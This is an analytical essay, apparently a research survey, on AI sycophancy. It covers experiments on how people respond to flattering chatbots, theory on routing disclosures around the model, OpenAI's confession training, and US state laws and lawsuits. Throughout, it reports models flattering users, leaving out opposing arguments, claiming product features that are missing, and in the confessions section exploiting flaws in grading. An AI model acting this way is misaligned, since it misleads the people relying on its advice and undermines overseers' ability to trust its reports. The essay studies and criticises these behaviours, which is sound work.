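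*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* assumes that a better assessment always produces a higher report, which rules out mergers. Anyone who knew the policy and which model they were using could work out the model's assessment from its report. Approval training doesn't guarantee that reports will follow assessments in this way. If raters can't check the facts, accuracy may add little to their approval, which corresponds to a high $L$. Many reports are also verdicts in words, and a model can't shift "flawed" upward slightly when the next word up is "sound".

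The most direct evidence comes from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which compares the model Llama-3-8b as a shopping assistant before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The assistant is told that a product has a feature the customer wants, told that it lacks the feature, or given no information about it. The customer sees only the price. The last two rows follow from the paper's results if the three situations are equally common.

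| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the feature when it is present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Claims the feature when it has no information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Claims the feature when it is missing | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Chance that the feature is present after such a claim | 73% | 39% |
| Mutual information | 0.47 bits | 0.11 bits |

The customer would start with a 33% chance of getting the feature, so the assistant's assurance is of little use after training. More than three-quarters of the information is lost, and even a customer who knew these rates couldn't recover it. Some information remains because the trained model still reports 26% of missing features as missing. Liang and colleagues found that the model's internal estimates of the facts had changed less than its claims.

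The test used a small, older model and recorded only three possible claims, so it could not show a constant shift. It does show that approval training can merge reports when the answer is a verdict. Besides stating outright falsehoods, the model misled by selecting true statements. This tactic, the closest to the silent café review, became the most harmful after training.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chat models trained in production, reports that users often clicked thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, and that reward models predicting those clicks gave too much weight to the mood of earlier messages. Neither flattery nor the earlier mood depends much on whether the latest answer is correct. This suggests that a model can earn approval by flattering users and improving the mood, even as what it tells them depends less on the facts.

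A developer could test for this by having a model score many café plans of known quality. A constant shift would raise every score by the same amount, while a merger would bring the scores for good and bad plans together. The average score would rise in both cases, so the developer couldn't use it to tell them apart.

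## Experiments on people who take advice from flattering models

Three studies from 2026 tested how real people respond to advice from flattering chatbots. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the studies compared the flattering chatbot with different things. In one, a sycophantic chatbot's advice pulled people away from what they were already inclined to do. In another, people who used an ordinary chatbot rarely discovered that they were wrong. In the third, flattery made people surer that they were right.

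### Advice compared with no advice

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the source of the model described earlier in which users subtract the average flattery, mainly reports an experiment. In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of thirty. Some decisions had a right answer, such as estimating which of two bags a marble came from. Others depended on taste or values, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger.

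Participants first said which way they were leaning. They made some decisions without help and others after chatting for about three minutes with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The opening message, which they could edit, stated their leaning. In some chats the chatbot behaved much like ChatGPT, and in others it had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning.

Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. The researchers listed arguments on both sides of every decision. Their regression implies that the chatbot raised about 40% of the arguments that supported a person's leaning and 26% of those that opposed it.

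Without a chat, the people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary.) The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and both groups moved toward the middle by similar amounts. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% predicted that the chatbot would push the groups further apart, and only 10% predicted a narrowing at least as large as the real one. The researchers had just answered questions about sycophancy, which may have influenced their predictions.

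A narrower gap isn't always an improvement, since a generous person and a selfish one can both be right about how much they want to give. The decisions with a right answer provide better evidence that the chatbot conveyed information, because it reduced people's errors on them by 0.12 standard deviations. The narrowing also depends somewhat on the measure used, and falls to 0.13 if people's confidence replaces their choices in the three yes-or-no decisions.

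### What happened when the chatbot flattered more

The chatbot instructed to build confidence raised 45% of the supporting arguments, only slightly more than the ordinary chatbot. It raised 15% of the opposing arguments, compared with 26% for the ordinary chatbot. Most of the added sycophancy therefore came from leaving out opposing arguments, as in the silent café review.

With this chatbot, the gap narrowed by only 0.03 standard deviations, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. People still moved toward whichever side the chatbot argued for, so communication doesn't seem to have collapsed. Useful information probably pulled the groups together while flattery pushed them apart, and the two effects roughly cancelled. The result also rules out the prediction, made by about a tenth of the experts, that obvious flattery would backfire and make people reconsider.

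Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot helped because its advice contained information and people allowed for its slant. The gap narrowed more in chats where the chatbot mentioned more checkable facts and, for decisions with a right answer, in chats where it mentioned a number close to that answer. Longer chats didn't narrow it more. They also found no sign that praise made criticism easier to accept.

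The initial gap was 1.03, so their model predicts that the gap will change by $w(2s-1.03)$, where $w$ is the weight people give to the advice and $s$ is the part of its slant that they fail to subtract. If people subtract the ordinary chatbot's slant exactly, then $s=0$, and the change of −0.22 implies that $w$ is about 0.21. The change of −0.03 for the more flattering chatbot then implies that $s$ is about 0.44. The stronger instructions therefore brought $s$ fairly close to 0.51, where the groups would start to move apart.

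But the results also fit people who subtract nothing. If they give the advice a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary chatbot's full slant is 0.30, the gap still narrows by 0.22. The experiment therefore shows that the advice conveys information despite the flattery, but the narrowing alone can't show that people discount the flattery.

The other evidence on discounting is mixed. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less, as one would expect if experience teaches people to discount flattery. But frequent users may differ in other ways.

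People may make a general allowance for flattery, but they don't seem to treat criticism from a flatterer as especially telling. A known flatterer's criticism should be stronger evidence than its praise. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, someone who knew a chatbot was fully sycophantic but factual would give its criticism about three times the weight of its praise, measured in log-odds. In Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chats, however, each extra supporting argument was associated with a gap 0.32 standard deviations wider, and each extra opposing argument with a gap 0.24 standard deviations narrower. These are correlations, and the chatbot's arguments partly depended on what people wrote to it.

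### Selected evidence compared with unbiased evidence

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to find a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. They guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another example from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. After two new examples, they gave a final guess. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people given this kind of puzzle tend to guess something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two".

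Suppose someone is 80% sure of that narrow rule and gives the correct one a 20% chance, and that one in ten sets of even numbers goes up by two. If she names the narrow rule and the chatbot picks 8-10-12 to fit it, she'll reason that this example is ten times as likely under her rule as under the other, and become 98% sure of hers. An example picked at random from all sets of even numbers would have refuted her rule nine times out of ten.

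Batista and Griffiths prove that examples chosen in this way bring people no closer to the truth on average. Let $p(h)$ be a person's belief in rule $h$, and let $p(d\mid h)$ be the probability of example $d$ under that rule. She names a rule $h^*$ with a probability equal to her belief in it, and the chatbot draws an example from that rule. Her average belief in $h$ afterwards is

$$\sum_d\Big[\sum_{h^*}p(h^*)\,p(d\mid h^*)\Big]\frac{p(d\mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'}p(h')\,p(d\mid h')}$$
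$$=\sum_d p(d\mid h)\,p(h)=p(h)$$

The square brackets contain the probability that example $d$ appears. This is also the denominator of Bayes' rule, so the two cancel. In the example, 82% of such people become 98% sure of the wrong rule and 18% abandon it, so their average belief in it stays at 80%. With random examples, that average would fall to about 10%.

The experiment gave different groups chatbots with different instructions:

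| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People with the unmodified chatbot did no better than those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those with the unmodified chatbot. More people in the random-example group dropped out before the end, but too few to explain a difference that large.

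Showing people unbiased examples helped more than contradicting them. The share of people who found the rule differed between the contradicting and confirming chatbots, but that difference could be due to chance. Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to make people feel intelligent but none about examples, and 11.8% of that group found the rule.

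Like the naive person in the simulation, participants gained confidence from selected examples. With the unmodified chatbot, the gain was only about 5 points. Nobody attempted the puzzle without a chatbot's examples, so the study can't show whether the unmodified chatbot was better than no help. The puzzle also had low stakes.

### Approval compared with disapproval

The third study measured flattery in 11 models and then tested its effects on 2,405 people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, report that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but the figure is a difference in percentage points. On 3,027 requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the user had done or planned in 39% of the answers that took a clear position. Based on counts in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues,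 the models' rates ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged 87%. On these requests, the models' average rate was therefore 48 points higher than the human rate, and more than twice as high.

These rates leave out answers without a clear position, which made up 57% to 86% of each model's answers. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had blamed the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. A model that made random mistakes would also have looked sycophantic on this test, because any mistake meant siding with the poster.

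In the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute where the forum had judged them in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Another 800 discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-round chat. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after approval than after disapproval, on scales of about seven points.

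| Rating | Imagined dispute, first study | Imagined dispute, second study | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

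In real conflicts, people who received approval were about 25% more convinced they were right, 10% less willing to repair the relationship, and 13% more willing to use the model again. When they wrote letters to the other person, half of those who had read approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read disapproval.

In the live chats, the comparison chatbot was instructed to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took neutral answers as approval. The results therefore show the difference between the effects of two slanted chatbots, not how much either one changed people's responses compared with no advice.

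In the live chats, the researchers assigned each chatbot's overall verdict at random, so it didn't depend on what the participant had done. Anyone who knew this would have ignored the verdict and considered only the arguments. Participants didn't know this, and the verdict clearly swayed them.

Other results also suggest that people didn't discount the flattering advice much. When the researchers told people that a reply came from an AI and not a human, people trusted it less, but flattery influenced them just as strongly. In the preprint, 7% of those who chatted with the approving chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% for the disapproving one. Flattery also had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, as the theory predicts.

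### How the results fit together

Flattering advice can still help, though flattery removes much of its value. In the earlier café example, the owner starts out 60% confident and knows that the model hides half of the flaws. Her expected squared error is 0.09 lower than with no advice, but 0.15 higher than with an honest model.

Even an owner who believes every report can benefit from the advice. Her error comes entirely from hidden flaws, so it is 0.4 times the share of flaws that the model hides. If the model hides half of them, her error is 0.20, compared with 0.24 without advice. The advice makes her error worse only if the model hides more than 60% of the flaws. Similarly, in Conlon and Schwardmann's results, ordinary flattery left some benefit and stronger flattery removed nearly all of it.

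Their experiment shows that some information gets through, but it has no honest chatbot for comparison, so it can't show how much more people might have learned. Batista and Griffiths come closer to measuring that loss, and in their puzzle it was large. The live chats of Cheng and colleagues don't measure whether information gets through or how much is lost. Their imagined disputes include a standard of accuracy, the forum's judgement, but by that standard the person was always in the wrong, so a chatbot that condemned everybody would have scored perfectly.

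The experiments also cover different topics. A chatbot can correct a mistaken estimate with a fact or a number, but a personal conflict rarely has a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may do more harm on topics closer to people's identities. But among the thirty decisions they studied, they found no significant difference between moral and other decisions, or between those with and without a right answer.

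Experiments on political attitudes by Rathje and colleagues (2025) include more of the necessary comparisons. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes groups whose chatbot validated their views, challenged them or talked about cats and dogs. Some of the experiments also had an unmodified chatbot. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the unmodified chatbots had no effect on attitudes, while the validating and challenging ones sometimes did. These experiments can separate the effect of flattery from that of disagreement, but they can't show which group ended up closer to the truth, because political attitudes can't be scored against correct answers.

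### Whether people prefer flattering advice

People often say they want the truth, but what they choose depends on the alternatives. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expect from AI.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Cheng and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. Of these people, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice.

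Conlon and Schwardmann instead compared a chatbot's ordinary level of flattery with a higher one. On a five-point scale, people rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, although that difference could be due to chance.

These findings are compatible if people like some validation but not an unlimited amount. A developer that trained on such preferences would avoid extreme flattery but have no reason to remove ordinary flattery. Consistent with this, all 102 other models in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey raised more supporting than opposing arguments, and the imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

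MIT IDE reports that some labs now let users choose from a menu of personality settings. Knowing the setting could help people discount flattery, but it could not help them recover arguments that the model left out.

### Measuring what people learn

None of these studies includes a developer with a disclosure policy, so none can show how much of the developer's information reaches the user. They also don't measure informativeness directly, because that requires the facts to vary. Batista and Griffiths used the same rule for everyone, so their results can't show whether people would hold different beliefs if the facts differed. A direct test would give people both sound and flawed café plans, with honest assessments for some and flattering ones for others, and record how confident they were in each plan afterwards. One could then calculate the squared error and the mutual information.

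A trial planned for May 2026, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, comes closer to this. Participants answer 40 multiple-choice questions and see an AI's response to 30 of them. They give each response a star rating and report how likely they think it is to be correct, with a financial incentive to report this accurately. The trial can compare participants' beliefs about the responses' accuracy with their ratings. It also varies when participants learn the correct answers, which bears on Gentzkow and Shapiro's prediction about audiences that can check the facts.

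## Disclosures that reach the person without passing through the model

In the earlier examples, the café owner learns about her plan only from the model, so she can't find out about a flaw the model leaves out. Adding a second model on the same path doesn't solve this, because it can't pass on a warning it never received. The developer could instead send some information directly to her.

Laclau, Renou and Venel (2020), in *Robust communication on networks*, worked out when a second route is enough. Their sender can reach the receiver only through intermediaries, who may want anything at all. They proved that the sender can still achieve whatever direct talk would have achieved if there are two paths to the receiver with no intermediary in common, and not otherwise. If every path runs through the same intermediary, it can behave exactly as it would if the facts were different, and the receiver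 can't tell. (A direct link to the receiver also works, for obvious reasons.)

### Checking and resending

Two paths aren't enough by themselves. If one adviser tells the café owner "sound" and another tells her "flawed", she knows that one of them is wrong but not which. Laclau and colleagues solve this by letting the sender hear what the intermediaries tell the receiver. With one intermediary on each path, their procedure has six stages:

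1. The sender gives both intermediaries the message.
2. In each of the next five stages, both intermediaries repeat the message to the sender and the receiver, each attaching a new random number.
3. Whenever the sender hears a wrong message, it tells both intermediaries who sent it, when, and with what number. An honest intermediary then keeps passing this accusation on to the receiver.

The procedure assumes that at most one party misbehaves at each stage, though it needn't be the same one each time. If both intermediaries send the same message at the same stage, it must be true. If they never agree, exactly one is honest at each of the five stages, so at least one has sent the true message three times. The receiver therefore trusts a message that one intermediary has sent three times, unless a valid accusation has arrived. An intermediary that lied three times would be caught, because the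 other must be honest at those stages and would deliver the accusation by the third lie. A false accusation fails because the accuser can't guess the random number.

The number of rounds grows quickly as intermediaries are added. With four intermediaries on the two paths, the procedure can take 28 rounds. It also depends on two-way communication, as Arieli and colleagues point out, while information in their own chains moves only one way.

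Applying this to a chatbot is again an inference. The developer has a second path, since it controls the app and can display text beside the conversation or send an email. If the conversation runs on its servers, it can usually check what the model wrote. But the sender in the theorem knows the facts, and the developer has never assessed the café plan. To check the model's answer, it would need another assessment, probably from a second model. If it trained both models on similar ratings, they might both miss the same flaw, which would break the assumption that only one misbehaves. The theorem also guarantees no better outcome than direct talk would, so a developer that wanted to mislead people could do so along both paths.

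### Notices required by law

The simplest disclosure that bypasses the model is a fixed message. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, requires notices from chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The New York Senate's *Notifications* (2025) states New York's similar rule in one sentence.

| | California, SB 243 | New York, section 1702 |
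|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 1, 2026 | November 5, 2025 |
| All users | A notice that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled | A notice that the user is not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours |
| Users known to be minors | A notice that they are talking to AI, and a reminder at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break | Nothing further |
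| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, and users can't sue |

The starting dates come from Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), and the New York penalties come from Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. California also requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and to publish their protocol for conversations about suicide. From July 1, 2027, they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all twelve states with such laws require operators to disclose that the user is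 talking to AI. Nine of those laws take effect in 2027.

Approval can't change a notice that ordinary software displays in fixed words. But both laws make the company responsible for the notice without specifying what must deliver it. If a company has the model give the notice in its own words, the model could soften it.

These notices carry no information about the café plan, because they are the same for sound plans and flawed ones. At best, they change how the owner reads the model's answer. But in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that a reply came from an AI didn't weaken the effect of flattery. The owner might not see a notice, since SB 243 exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

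### System cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested the model and what they found. The card can include how often the model flatters people, which is more useful than a fixed notice.

Suppose the café owner, who starts out 60% confident in her plan, reads an accurate card saying that the model hides half of all flaws. If she had trusted the model completely, reading the card would lower her expected squared error from 0.20 to 0.15, as in the earlier examples. The card can't lower it further because it doesn't show whether the model hid a flaw in her own plan. A single average also may not describe her kind of question, since a model can flatter much more on some subjects than on others, as Anthropic found with Claude.

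She also has to read the card, and no developer seems to have published figures on how many users do. That number matters for users who don't read the card too, because a card can restrain a model trained on approval only if enough people respond to the card.

Take users who start out 30% confident and click thumbs-up when they are at least 50% confident. Suppose a share $r$ of them know from the card how many flaws the model hides, and the rest believe all praise. If the model hides 3/7 of the flaws, everyone who hears praise approves, which is 60% of users. If it hides every flaw, the readers learn nothing from its praise and don't approve, but everybody else does. Hiding everything therefore earns less approval only if

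$$1-r<0.6,\qquad\text{or}\qquad r>0.4$$

In this example, the card has no effect on the model unless more than 40% of users have read and understood it. Even then, ordinary preference training wouldn't create this pressure, because raters compare answers to a single prompt.

The developer writes the card, so the model's payoff from approval doesn't directly shape it. But the developer chooses which tests to run and has a product to sell. A card that nobody outside the company can check is also cheap talk.

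### Confessions

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, a December 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, describes a method that might correct a particular answer, which neither a notice nor a card can do. After the model answers, it is asked for a separate report, called a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, both stated and implied, assesses whether it followed them, and notes anything it was unsure about.

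A second model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession does not affect the score for the original answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a fault. In the theory's terms, the model may have an approval payoff when it answers, but its interests match the reader's when it confesses, so it has no incentive to lie then.

The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to bring out bad behaviour, including hallucination, ignoring instructions and exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. On average, the model both misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often it hides the fact. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for instance, it would have concealed about 22% of its failures. The researchers found that it often confessed when its answer contained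 a lie or left out a shortcoming, and that training modestly improved its honesty.

For the café plan, an ideal confession would read something like "I noticed that the plan needs a third of customers to subscribe, and I didn't mention it." This would correct the particular answer, which no general warning can do. But a confession can cover only problems the model detected, so if the model missed this one, even an honest confession would leave the owner misinformed. The judge also has to recognise a dishonest confession, which is harder for a business plan than for a coding task with tests to run.

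A confession doesn't meet Laclau and colleagues' condition, because the same model is on both paths. OpenAI rewards the confession separately rather than using a second intermediary. That may be enough, but only if approval doesn't affect the reward for confessing. If a developer showed confessions to users and trained on their reactions, the model could learn to write confessions that people liked. OpenAI presented the method as a proof of concept that reveals bad behaviour but doesn't prevent it, so somebody still has to decide whether the person sees the confession.

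### What the attorneys general asked for

On December 9, 2025, 42 Attorneys General (2025) from US states, territories and the District of Columbia wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They objected to "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and blamed them partly on training that gives too much influence to human feedback, such as thumbs-up data. They warned that such outputs might break laws on defective products, deceptive practices and the duty to warn users of risks. They asked the companies to commit to 16 demands by January 16, 2026.

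Several of the demands would get information to people without going through the model. Companies would have to keep a warning about harmful outputs permanently visible on the screen where people type, so users would at least not have to find a document. They would have to release safety test results, including results for sycophancy, before launching a model, and publish statistics on complaints. They would also have to notify users "promptly, clearly, and directly" if they were exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs. A few months earlier, Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) had posed similar questions for companies, including how they had informed individual users exposed to dangerous flattery.

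Of these demands, individual notification is the closest to checking and resending. The table shows how much a notification could be worth to the café owner when the model hides half of all flaws. The last row assumes that the developer runs a separate check that catches 70% of the hidden flaws with no false alarms, and notifies her before she signs the lease.

| What she gets besides the model's answer | Belief after praise | Expected squared error |
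|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and she trusts the model | 100% | 0.20 |
| A notice that it is an AI, and she still trusts it | 100% | 0.20 |
| The true rate at which it hides flaws | 75% | 0.15 |
| That rate, and a correction if the check finds a hidden flaw | 91% if no correction arrives | 0.055 |

A confession that revealed 70% of hidden flaws would help her just as much. If the check also flagged one in ten sound plans, and she knew this, her error would rise to 0.096, still well below her error with the card alone. The check would not help if it missed the same flaws as the model. It would also require the developer to examine private conversations, which some users may not want.

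### Lawsuits and new laws since the letter

State officials have since moved from requests to legal action. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12, 2026, on behalf of 42 states, in a subpoena that covered sycophancy among other subjects. Florida sued the company the same month. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that an analysis of 47,000 conversations had found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence by itself, because it doesn't show how often "yes" was the right answer.

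Eight more states sued on October 14, and the attorneys general of five of them had signed the letter. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). In a reply quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections in its models. A break reminder can reach the user without passing through the model, but like the legal notices, it is unrelated to whether a particular answer was right.

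Lawmakers have also begun to regulate flattery itself. California's SB 1119, which OpenAI supports, was signed on September 10, 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The enacted text replaces SB 243's special duties toward known minors with broader ones that begin on July 1, 2027 (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*). Companies must then take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with children. They must also undergo independent audits, but any audit report the attorney general obtains stays confidential. The public gets only a "high-level description" of the company's protections, which is less than a good system card would provide.

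New York's governor signed a stricter law on October 28 that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York Senate, 2026), prohibits outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy" with minors and allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It covers nearly any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, except those limited to purposes such as customer service. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Justine Gluck, who sees a shift from basic disclosures toward regulating how companies design chatbots. She also warns that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which could complicate enforcement.

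These laws are meant to change the intermediary rather than bypass it. Both also limit what a chatbot can remember about a minor from earlier conversations, which should give it fewer hints about what the user wants to hear. The restrictions may do little for the café owner, because companies can lift them for users they have established are adults.

It is also harder to prohibit omitting a flaw than to prohibit praise. A model could comply with California's wording by reviewing a teenager's business plan in a neutral tone and never mentioning the subscription problem. New York's ban on sycophancy might cover that omission, but the law doesn't define sycophancy. It also prohibits outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, so "I don't think this plan will work" could be a violation too, and the model would have to state the problem as a fact about the plan.
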